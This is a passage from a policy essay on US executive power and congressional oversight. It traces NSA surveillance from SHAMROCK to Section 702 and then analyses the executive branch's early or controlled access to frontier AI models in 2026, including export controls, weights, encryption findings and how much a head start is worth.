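L. Britt Snider, a young lawyer on the Church Committee's staff, was assigned to find out what the NSA had done. In *Recollections of the Church Committee's Investigation of NSA*, he writes that Congress's research service could offer only one paragraph from a government manual and an inaccurate magazine article. Retired employees complained about how parking spaces were allocated. The two Senate committees that funded the NSA each had one staff member cleared to deal with it, and those staff members had budget figures but nothing on oversight.

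In May 1975 a presidential commission gave the Church Committee the CIA's list of its own past misdeeds. The list mentioned a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams, and a request that the NSA monitor antiwar activists. For weeks the NSA didn't answer questions about the office. It then offered to brief only Church and the senior Republican, John Tower, but committee staff could not get the two senators together. In August *The New York Times* published a leak about the eavesdropping, and the NSA decided to explain itself.

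The official the NSA sent did not know when SHAMROCK had begun or who had approved it, and thought that only Louis Tordella, the agency's retired deputy director, could tell the whole story. Tordella, interviewed at home, said that one lower-level manager had run the programme from 1952 to 1970, and that he himself had sometimes gone years without hearing about it.

Other insiders knew of activities that contradicted the agency's account. In The Intercept's *The NSA and Me* (2014), the journalist James Bamford recalls coming across eavesdropping at a station in Sabana Seca, Puerto Rico, and then learning in 1975 that the NSA claimed to have shut down all its questionable operations a year and a half earlier. The committee also received information that the NSA was still monitoring telephone circuits to South America. NSA officials confirmed this and said that since June 1973 the purpose had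 been foreign intelligence rather than drugs.

At the NSA's first public hearing, on 29 October 1975, Church warned that the agency "could be turned inward and used against our own people", according to the transcript in the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities*. The committee then published its findings on SHAMROCK despite President Ford's personal appeals not to. The NSA did not disclose a further file, which one of its employees had been holding, until March 1976, when the committee's final report was going to press.

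### The 1978 law and the way around it

The Church Committee pointed out that no statute banned watch lists, so the NSA could start another "at any time upon order of the Executive". Congress responded by passing the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. To wiretap someone in the United States for foreign intelligence, the government generally had to persuade a special court that met in secret that the target was probably a foreign power or its agent. The law also covered deliberately selecting a known American's international messages, as the NSA had done under MINARET.

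The internet then made foreign and domestic messages harder to separate, as the NSA told the incoming Bush administration in a report called *Transition 2001*. The agency warned that tapping the internet mixes protected messages with targeted ones and that existing privacy policies needed rethinking, according to Richelson's (2000) summary in *The National Security Agency Declassified*, an online collection that later added the report.

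In October 2001, after the September attacks, President Bush secretly told the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court approval. The administration informed a handful of congressional leaders, who could not discuss it with their staff. Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told Vice President Cheney in a handwritten letter in 2003 that he could not evaluate the programme without staff or lawyers. In March 2004 senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of it, and Bush made changes. James Risen and Eric Lichtblau revealed the programme in *The New York Times* in December 2005, after the paper had held the story for about a year at the administration's request.

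Congress responded in July 2008 with a lasting law that legalised much of this kind of surveillance. Section 702 of the amended law lets the agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including their messages to and from Americans. The Congressional Research Service explains that the court approves the programme's rules for up to a year at a time, but not each target. Congress also protected the telephone companies from lawsuits over their earlier help.

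In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for an NSA contractor, gave journalists a large collection of secret documents. One was a court order requiring a Verizon company to hand over records of the numbers, times and durations of all its customers' calls, but not the conversations. The NSA had been collecting such records in bulk since October 2001, first on the president's authority and from 2006 under secret orders of the surveillance court.

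The congressional oversight committees knew about the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, a member of the Senate Intelligence Committee, publicly asked the director of national intelligence, James Clapper, whether the NSA collected any kind of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered no, "not wittingly". Wyden knew this was wrong but could not say so without revealing classified information. In May 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the bulk collection, and the following month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended it.

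The executive's most direct known intrusion on its overseers in this period was a search of computer files, which required no interception. Senate Intelligence Committee staff were investigating the CIA's interrogation of terrorism suspects, and the CIA required them to read its documents on a computer network it ran, part of which was reserved for the committee. In January 2014, CIA officers searched that part because they suspected the staff had obtained an internal CIA review. The committee's chair, Dianne Feinstein, described the search on the Senate floor in March. The CIA's director, John Brennan, at first denied that the agency had hacked the committee. In July, the CIA's inspector general found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's files or arranged for others to do so, and Brennan apologised. A board that the CIA set up recommended no punishment, and Congress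 passed no law in response.

### How long correction took

The table counts exposure from the first substantial press report or public speech, and a remedy from the law that Congress passed in response.

| Episode | Start | Exposure | Legal remedy | Years from start to exposure | Years from exposure to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAMROCK | Aug 1945 | Aug 1975 | Oct 1978 | 30.0 | 3.2 |
| MINARET (protest watch list) | Oct 1967 | Aug 1975 | Oct 1978 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
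| Warrantless interception | Oct 2001 | Dec 2005 | July 2008 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| Bulk telephone records | Oct 2001 | June 2013 | June 2015 | 11.7 | 2.0 |
| CIA search of Senate files | Jan 2014 | Mar 2014 | None | 0.2 | None |

Where Congress did legislate, it took between two and just over three years after the public found out. The time before exposure varied far more, from four years to thirty. Exposure usually took longer than legislation, but the CIA search came out quickly because it affected senators, who could speak about it in public.

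These figures probably make the system look better than it is, because the table cannot include undiscovered abuses. The date for the telephone records is also debatable, because *USA Today* reported in May 2006 that the NSA was building a database of Americans' calls, though the government did not confirm it. If that report counts as the disclosure, the programme stayed secret for less than five years and then continued for another nine. The newspaper's allegation evidently had less effect than the publicly available court order.

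### Did the system correct itself?

The continuity argument depends on the answer being yes, and there is a good case for it. After 1978, a statute governed the NSA, and a court and two permanent committees oversaw it. *The Time Of Investigations, Part 2 of 2*, an official NSA history, says the agency and the Church Committee "learned to work together" after a period of adjustment. The House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) calls Section 702 the government's "most overseen" tool for collecting foreign intelligence.

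Later disputes also give this view some support. The FBI can search Section 702 data for Americans' messages without a warrant, and Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval rules into law in 2024. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports, from official figures, that these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, a federal district court in February 2025 became the first to hold that such searches generally need a warrant. The case then returned to a federal appeals court.

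Congress has struggled to reduce the Section 702 surveillance programme. Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but collection continued because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had approved another year of it in March. The Brennan Center, which wants a warrant requirement, calculates that this approval lasts until March 2027. The number of foreign targets grew from 129,080 in 2017 (HSToday, *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*) to 349,823 in 2025. According to the House Democrats' fact sheet, the programme contributed to 63 percent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing.

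Any legislator would find it hard to end such a productive source of intelligence. In November 2026 the programme's supporters in both parties were trying to renew it before the new Congress convened in January. Baratta (2026) objects in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* that they want to use the annual defence bill to renew it, even though the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform it.

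The discoveries also fit a less comforting reading, in which correction came late and depended on leaks, journalists and willing insiders. A newspaper or a leaker revealed each of the four interception programmes to the public, and a leak in the 1970s got the NSA to talk to the Senate. Public attention also fades. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* (2026) suggests that Americans probably last debated surveillance powers widely after the Snowden disclosures.

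This reading leaves out the government's own lawyers, who helped to stop the watch list in 1973 and forced changes to the warrantless programme in 2004. But those corrections happened in secret, and the officials who made them could have secretly reversed them.

On balance, the oversight system was fairly good at repairing abuses it knew about but bad at discovering them. Calling this self-correction gives the institutions credit that belongs partly to the people who disclosed the abuses. The history of signals intelligence is therefore reassuring about AI only if someone outside the executive will still find out about abuses, which is less likely if software replaces many of the people who might have leaked.

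Even so, signals intelligence changed the balance between the branches more in degree than in kind. In 1975 the Senate lacked staff with clearances, and a few persistent lawyers made a great difference. In 2013 the Senate committee had cleared staff and knew about the telephone records programme. It could have started the formal procedure for making the programme public but did not. Those checks could have worked if the committee had been willing to use them.

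### What interception could not do

Interception supplied information, but people had to do everything else. The official who briefed Snider said that in practice nobody looked at ordinary Americans' telegrams, because "we're too busy just keeping up with the real stuff". Tordella, however, admitted that the NSA had picked out some Americans' telegrams by name. The same limit applied to the drug monitoring. Its main listening station sent fewer than one in ten intercepted calls to headquarters, which passed on fewer than one in ten of those, so less than one percent reached another agency.

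The watch list produced about 2,000 reports of little value between 1969 and 1973. The Church Committee heard testimony that most concerned private matters, or rallies that were already public knowledge. To turn such reports into an advantage over Congress, officials would have had to work out which mattered, find the weak point in an investigation and plan how to exploit it. The equipment that sorted telegrams by name could do none of this, nor could it write a legal defence of the programme or draft answers to a committee's questions. Officials and lawyers had to do that work, and some, like Houston at the CIA, concluded that what they were working on might be illegal and said so.

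## What access does the executive have now, and how exclusive is it?

By December 2026 the executive branch had earlier or fuller use of several frontier models, but it was not known to have exclusive use of any. Private companies build these models, and each company has access to its own model first. During the year the executive mostly gained a say in who else could use the models.

"Access" can mean three things here. An agency may use a model before other people can, which gives it a head start. It may decide who else can use the model, which lets it prolong that head start by excluding people. Or it may hold the model's weights, the numbers set during training that a computer needs to run the model. An agency with the weights can run the model without help from the company that trained it and, with enough skill, retrain it to ignore the company's restrictions.

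### The executive order of June 2026

The central public document is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June. Under the order, the NSA, the Treasury and CISA (the agency that protects civilian government networks) design classified tests of how well an AI model can hack. The NSA director consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". A company can ask for this decision while still developing the model. If the model qualifies, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to choose those partners.

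None of this is compulsory, and under one clause the order can't be read as authorizing a mandatory licence or advance clearance. But the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) that the order names no consequences for a company that declines, which could leave agencies room to create incentives. The Brennan Center asks in *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) what would happen if the 30 days ran out while the testers and the company still disagreed. Formally, the company could release its model anyway, but it would know that it might face legal and financial retaliation.

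The procedure selects models only for their hacking ability, so a model that wrote excellent legal briefs but was poor at breaking into computers would not qualify. The order leaves the agencies and companies to agree on how the government may use a model during the 30 days, and those uses need not be limited to testing.

Congress and the courts have no part in the procedure. The order directs the Department of Homeland Security to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get covered models where appropriate. It doesn't provide similar help for the Senate Intelligence Committee, although it doesn't stop a company from giving the committee access.

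A second directive from June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), has no hacking threshold. It orders the military and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". It also gives them 120 days to revise their buying procedures to close a "capability gap" between the AI available to the public and that available to national security staff. The White House thought the public had better AI than many of those staff.

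### Using the models early

The NSA had access to a frontier model that the public lacked before any order provided for such access. In February the Pentagon had moved to cut off Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" because the company would not drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Yet by April the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, the first version of Anthropic's restricted model, according to two sources in Axios's *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Anthropic had given the model to about 40 organisations but named only 12. The NSA's British counterparts also had access, through the UK's AI Security Institute.

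Other parts of the executive had less access. Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that CISA did not have Mythos in late April, although Anthropic had briefed the agency on what the model could do. Some banks did have it. At that point, access was limited to a few dozen chosen organisations, which included some government agencies but not others.

The NSA seems to have used Mythos mainly for hacking and for defending against it, work the agency has always done. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026), current and former officials told The New York Times that the agency was testing the defences of American military networks and how well the model found weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

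Congress learned about some of the executive's use of frontier AI second-hand. In June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official then told an editor at The Economist that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was a controlled exercise to test the security of internal networks. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* gives both accounts. People outside the agency could not easily tell whether Warner was wrong or the official was playing down what happened.

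Early access was also less useful than it sounds, because the agencies were short of chips. In May the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy them, according to current and former officials cited in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, first published in The New York Times. Classified networks run in data centres physically separate from commercial ones. Those centres lacked the Nvidia chips that the newest versions of ChatGPT required, so the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not run those versions on their secret networks. Even with the money, they would have had to wait for Amazon and other providers to build new centres.

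Congress still had to approve the $9 billion for the largest part of this expansion. Meanwhile, the administration was shifting $800 million from other purposes to get some of the computing capacity sooner.

The shortage helped Anthropic keep its restrictions. Mythos could run on older chips, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, authorised the NSA to continue using it despite the Pentagon's designation. Officials said the government and Anthropic were finalising a classified contract that would bar the agency from using the model on Americans' data. The contract left out the phrase "any lawful use", which the Pentagon had demanded from Anthropic and obtained from other companies. The White House wanted to use the contract as a template for other suppliers.

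This limit is valuable given what the NSA did with its watch lists, and it is unusual for a supplier to seek one. The telegraph companies of 1945 sought legal protection only for themselves. But the government and Anthropic could change their classified contract without telling anyone, and outsiders can neither read nor enforce it. The officials also said the spy agencies were comfortable with the restriction because the law already limited what they could collect on Americans. The restriction therefore partly restates existing rules, and these agencies have broken such rules before.

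### Deciding who else may use them

The White House was already influencing the list of users in the spring. Anthropic proposed adding about 70 companies to the 50 or so organisations that then had Mythos, and the White House rejected the plan. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which cites The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors. But by June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic had expanded the programme to roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries.

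The executive's most forceful intervention came on 12 June, ten days after the June order. Five senators later gave these dates in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). The Commerce Department used a rarely invoked export-control power to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two new models, Mythos 5 and its public counterpart, Fable 5. The directive covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The department cited an undisclosed national security concern. Officials later described the concern as a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

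The directive took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone worldwide. Anthropic and the department then negotiated in private. A defined set of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. The Brennan Center notes that the episode began before the classified tests in the June order could have existed.

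The executive had also cut off some of its own staff. In June, some NSA analysts learned that they were losing Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. An American official said the NSA's teams for testing network security had been using the model under Anthropic's early-access programme, so they lost their authority to use it when the programme stopped. A president with fully exclusive access could not lose a model when a company's programme stopped.

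On 26 June, after discussions with the administration, OpenAI limited public access to its next model, GPT-5.6, although no directive or known law required it to. It released the model to the public in July. OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose its two best products for two weeks, which may have been enough to persuade it to wait.

In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, the kind of clearinghouse the June order had called for, where companies and agencies share and fix software flaws that AI finds. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies could use new frontier models early. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen the members of their own early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. A White House official replied that the government does not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that taking part was voluntary.

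The official's denial and The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* can both be accurate, although the article treats the denial as contradicting the facts. The official denied only approving a release, which is different from approving a list of early users. The June order provides for the government to help select trusted partners, but it is unclear whether a company can reject the government's choices. Companies were also unsure, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, which described membership of the trusted-partner programme as possibly one of the most sought-after in corporate America.

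The senators' letter of 3 August shows how much of this Congress did not know. The senators asked the administration to name the standards it used, the legal powers it relied on, the officials who decided, and any route of appeal. They also asked about any changes to a model that officials had demanded from a company, formally or informally, perhaps under threat of an export control. If officials have made such demands, they influence what a model will do for everyone as well as who can use it. The senators also reminded the administration that Congress delegated the power to impose export controls, so the executive must keep Congress informed when it uses them.

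Later that month the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, told a conference in Maryland, "We want access to all the models." He did not name the companies in discussions with the agency or say whether any had given it an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials finalised the rest of the framework in August but did not publish it.

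In October President Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. The members named by The Associated Press in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) all came from the executive branch or from an agency whose chairman the president had chosen. They included the Pentagon's Emil Michael and the head of the Federal Trade Commission. The group reports to Trump and Wiles. It puts the person who oversees the intelligence agencies at the head of AI policy in general, but its existence is not evidence of secret access, because its stated tasks are broad and mostly public, such as consulting consumers and religious organisations.

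The strongest claim about the executive's control came in December, in VandeHei's *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026). VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and thinks it probably helps explain why Trump chose Clayton.

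If VandeHei is right, the voluntary system has become something close to a licence, although the June order explicitly states that it does not create one. The article does not name the models or explain what rejecting one involved, so it is hard to know how much weight to give the claim. The claim is believable, though, because the administration had already shown publicly in June that it could get a model withdrawn. VandeHei approves of the cooperation, calling it "smart, proactive thinking".

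### Holding the weights

No public document gives the executive ownership of the weights of a leading closed model, meaning one that a company keeps on computers it controls or rents, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. The executive has instead been limiting what the owners can do.

In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Defense One lists several forms of access, including using a model through a service that the company runs and having a version installed inside the government's own environment. In a dispute, a company can switch off a service, but it would struggle to reach a copy inside a network with no connection to the internet.

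The June memorandum pushes agencies towards the second arrangement. They must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable an AI system that national security staff depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also, as far as the law allows, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, subject to waivers of up to a year. An agency with those guarantees would have much of the practical benefit of owning the model without owning it.

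In September a federal appeals court strengthened the executive's position by upholding, by two votes to one, one of the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. If a supplier's continuing influence counts as a risk, the obvious remedy is a copy of the model that the supplier can't control. The law is not settled, however, because a federal court in California had ruled in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

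Agencies can already hold the weights of open-weight models, and the memorandum encourages them to adapt open-source technology. Congress can download the same files, so the models the executive can possess most fully are ones that others can have too.

### The weaknesses in encryption

The cryptographic discoveries of 2026 reversed the pattern of the 1970s, because private companies made them and then reported them to the government. VandeHei writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

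The conversations had been going on privately since the summer. The administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China might steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted only a small team, coordinating with the agency, to do any further research. At the start of December the NSA publicly warned organisations to upgrade their encryption, sooner than even the companies had expected, and published instructions.

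In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. Newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected, and the companies saw no immediate threat. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause.

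The NSA may already have known of the weaknesses, as it had known of differential cryptanalysis when IBM found it. Asking for a pause would make sense either way, to protect an advantage if it knew or to gain time to protect the country's own messages if it didn't.

However much the executive knew, it did not control the discovery. It relied on the companies to tell it about the discovery and had to ask them to stop. Two companies had also made the discovery separately, which suggests that others can. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser drew that conclusion in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), which argues for careful disclosure but against slowing research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories.

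The public learned within months that the weaknesses existed, but it still does not know what they are. Only a small number of company researchers and officials know the mathematics, as was the case with IBM's, and VandeHei does not mention any congressional committee among those the companies told. On this one subject, the executive and the companies together may have nearly exclusive access, although neither has it alone.

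### What a month's head start is worth

Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026 it found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the 30 days in the June order are worth

14 × 30 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.2 points.

An earlier draft of the order reportedly had a window of up to 90 days, equivalent to about 3.5 points. Trump withdrew that draft in May, reportedly because he worried it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

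For comparison, Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed ones. In December 2026 the best open-weight models, which are Chinese, were still some months behind. The table lists these leads alongside those of earlier secret technologies.

| Capability | Who catches up | Length of lead | Index points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered frontier model, June order | Trusted partners | Up to 30 days | 1.2 |
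| Covered frontier model, withdrawn draft | Trusted partners | Up to 90 days | 3.5 |
| Best closed models, 2025 estimate | Anyone who can run an open-weight model | About 3 months | 3.5 |
| Atomic bomb | The Soviet Union | 4 years | |
| Public-key cryptography | University researchers | 2 to 6 years | |
| Differential cryptanalysis | University researchers | About 16 years | |
| Detailed satellite pictures | American customers | 39 years | |

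Americans outside the government waited about 475 times as long for detailed satellite pictures as a trusted partner must wait for frontier AI under the order. In duration alone, the executive's lead in AI is very short by the standards of classified technology.

The executive's lead over Congress is larger than 1.2 points, however. The 30 days end when trusted partners get the model, and the public may wait longer. The NSA was using Mythos Preview in April, and the public could use Fable 5 by 12 June, a wait of about two months, or 2.3 points. Fable 5 also came with restrictions on finding software flaws, so the NSA kept an advantage in hacking over ordinary customers even after the public release.

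Companies also improve their models in steps that an average hides, so a given month may bring no change or a model that can do something new. Suppose a model let an agency, as its first user, decrypt messages it had already stored. Thirty days might be enough to read the important ones, and the agency would still know what they said after everyone else got the model. Satellites gave a less lasting advantage, because a photograph of a missile site goes out of date.

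There are also reasons to lower the figure. An agency that gets a model on day one may still be behind the public in its most secret work if it can't run the model on its classified network until it has new chips, as the spy agencies were in May. Staff also need time to learn what a model is good for, while the companies that trained it will have been using it all along.

If progress were twice as fast, the same 30 days would be worth 2.3 points. Each new model also opens a new window, so the executive could keep a one-month lead for years. That lead would stay the same size unless using it helped the executive pull further ahead.

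### Will everyone else catch up?

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the speed at which a military technology spreads depends on how much it costs and how far an organisation must change to use it. Aircraft carriers spread slowly because they are expensive and require a great deal of organisational change. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compares AI to the combustion engine or electricity rather than to a weapon. Where commercial companies drive its development, others will copy it fairly quickly and the first user's advantage will be short, but the advantage may last for purely military uses that no business has a reason to develop.

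*Engines of Power* (2023), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, goes further. It examines how electricity changed armed forces and finds that general-purpose technologies take effect slowly and across the whole organisation. Countries with a broad base of skilled people and industry benefit more than whoever acquires the technology first. If AI is similar, a month's early access gives little advantage, because the holder can't reorganise its work in a month.

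The events of 2026 fit this fairly well. Commercial companies built the models, two of them found the same kind of weakness in encryption, and chips and procurement delayed the agencies with the earliest access. In July, within weeks of the release of Fable and GPT-5.6, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released earlier models with open weights, launched Kimi K3. It matched or exceeded both models on at least one independent benchmark. One benchmark doesn't establish that the models are equal, but no foreign equivalent of CORONA's spy satellite pictures went on sale within weeks of the first ones.

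The pace at which factories adopted electricity may not be a good guide to how quickly the executive, or anyone else, will adopt AI. Factory owners had to rewire their buildings and buy new machines, whereas AI arrives as software, and a capable model can help with its own installation.

The more serious reply is that governments can slow the spread on purpose. An administration could lengthen the 30 days, keep the list of trusted partners short, or use export controls to hold a model back altogether. It could also take over development itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would have some form of national AI project by 2027 or 2028. The government would not have to release a model from such a project, and the commercial pressure to share it that Horowitz describes would be gone.

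Secrecy of that sort might also slow competitors. Developers can build a cheaper model through distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. The June memorandum directs agencies to help companies defend against "malicious distillation attacks". If competitors rely heavily on this method, their lag is as short as three months partly because they can query the best American models. It would grow if those models were withdrawn from the market, though no one knows by how much.

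But competition with China has so far limited this gatekeeping, because a president who wants to keep American companies ahead cannot withhold their best products from customers for long. The five senators warned that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June directive. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, responded to Kimi K3 by writing, "This is how you lose the AI race." The administration appears to feel this pressure. It cut the draft order's window by two thirds and lifted its export controls after 18 days.

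A president who feared China's progress enough might instead move the best work into a closed government project. In that case, the satellite monopoly is a discouraging precedent for Congress, because it lasted until foreign suppliers broke it. Congress's wait for a comparable model would depend largely on how fast Chinese companies could build one and whether a Senate committee was willing to run it.

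## Is general-purpose cognitive labour a broader advantage than a specialised capability?

Frontier AI can help with far more of the executive's work than a satellite or a wiretap could, including jobs that previously only people could do, such as writing the government's side of a lawsuit. But most of these tasks do not require the best model. A president could use AI that anyone can rent to do much of what worries Rozenshtein, and exclusive access matters most for a few specialised skills, such as hacking.

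### What makes a technology general

In 1995 the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that spreads through most of the economy, keeps improving for a long time, and prompts its users to invent other things that make it more useful. Their examples included the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor. Factories, for example, had arranged their machines around a shaft turned by one steam engine, and at first many owners just replaced the engine with a large electric motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and redesigned the building to suit.

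AI fits this definition well. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as able to fill in forms, do online research, draft summaries, analyse scientific data, build websites and test software. Models also improve every few months. Most of the complementary inventions are still to come, since an agency has to work out how to connect a model to its records and how to check its output.

Reconnaissance satellites improved greatly, but they only ever showed what was on a particular piece of ground at a particular time. A capable model can also attempt the work that follows from such images, from planning a response to helping to justify it to Congress.

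In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that broad technical advances have often shifted the balance between nations more than any single weapon. One of their examples is the marine chronometer, a clock for commercial navigation that let European navies reach countries they had never threatened before. The paper comes from OpenAI, which sells general-purpose AI, and it is about relations between states. If anything, the argument applies better to the three branches of government, because they compete through briefs, budgets, reports and speeches rather than weapons, and a language model can produce all of these documents.

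The same generality makes AI hard to keep from others. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, point out that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, the scarce material that lets governments control who builds a bomb. Chips come closest, but people smuggle them and better algorithms reduce the need for them. AI also becomes more valuable by degrees, whereas a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not.

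A congressional committee whose model is three months behind the executive's can still use it to summarise documents and draft questions nearly as well. But if only the newest model can break a certain cipher, the committee's model is no help with that task. Exclusive access therefore matters most when AI is used as a specialised capability, and least for the general work that distinguishes it from earlier classified technologies such as satellites.

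### Where the branches meet

The executive deals with Congress and the courts through several kinds of written work. The discussion below covers what AI could do in each, not what agencies are known to be doing.

The Justice Department could use models to draft filings in hundreds of cases at once and to search everything a judge has written for clues to which arguments would persuade them. But its opponents can rent similar models, and the judge still decides the case. The department would probably gain the most against plaintiffs with little money, unless AI also makes their lawyers cheaper.

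Legal opinions are a more worrying case because no opponent argues the other side. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advises the president on what the law allows. Agencies normally treat its opinions as binding, and some of them are secret. A model could draft a plausible defence of almost any policy in an afternoon, so an official would no longer need a talented lawyer to spend weeks writing one, though for now a person would still have to sign it.

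Congress created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) in 1974, partly so that it would not have to rely on the president's budget figures. AI could help the White House compare thousands of spending plans and find money that it can legally move from one purpose to another. CBO analysts could run the same model, but they would need data that the agencies hold.

AI could speed up rule-making. Before an agency issues most major regulations, it has to publish a proposal, invite public comments and respond to the important ones, which can take years. A model could sort a million comments and draft the replies in days, while opponents would still have to challenge each finished rule separately in court. Overseers already have some help. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has a working tool that groups public comments by theme so that auditors can examine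 how an agency reviewed them.

AI can help either side in an investigation. An agency that has to give a committee its records could use AI to find the damaging ones first and prepare explanations. It could also bury them in two million pages of harmless email, which used to be a good tactic against a committee with a dozen staff. A committee with its own models could read all two million pages, but not any that the agency withheld.

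### Emergencies, enforcement and messaging

Three of the mechanisms in Rozenshtein's lecture expand what a president can do. Rozenshtein thinks existing tools, or those of the next few years, are enough for all three. None of the three mechanisms requires exclusive access.

Courts usually defer to presidents in a crisis. Lincoln blockaded Southern ports on his own authority, and later presidents have relied on emergency laws that Congress passed. In Rozenshtein's account, these powers stayed within bounds because wars and crises ended. But AI could give foreign attackers a permanent ability to threaten power grids and banks. A president might respond to a 48-hour attack by monitoring network traffic and screening payments, and the monitoring would continue after the attack ended.

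This mechanism depends on America's enemies also having capable AI, so the spread of AI, which is reassuring under the continuity argument, would strengthen it. Lasting emergencies are also older than Rozenshtein suggests, since more than 40 national emergencies were still in force in 2025, according to the lecture itself. Courts sometimes reject claims of emergency power, as they did when President Truman seized the steel mills in 1952.

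Exclusive access would matter at one point in the chain, because if a president announced that a classified model had detected a threat, nobody without a comparable model and the same data could check the claim. Something similar happened on a small scale in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models over an undisclosed security concern. Rozenshtein suggests that emergency declarations should lapse after 30 or 60 days unless renewed. This would help whether or not the emergency involved AI, although a president could veto such a law.

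The enforcement argument is that AI could remove the limit on how many violations of the law officials can pursue. The United States has thousands of criminal laws and millions of regulations, so officials have always had to choose which violations to pursue. The Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* and later cases that judges should generally not review a decision to leave a violation alone, because agencies have limited resources. In Rozenshtein's example, a single AI system finds everyone who has overstayed a visa and automatically starts a case against each of them. The president could defend this as merely carrying out the laws Congress wrote, even though Congress set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore most minor offences.

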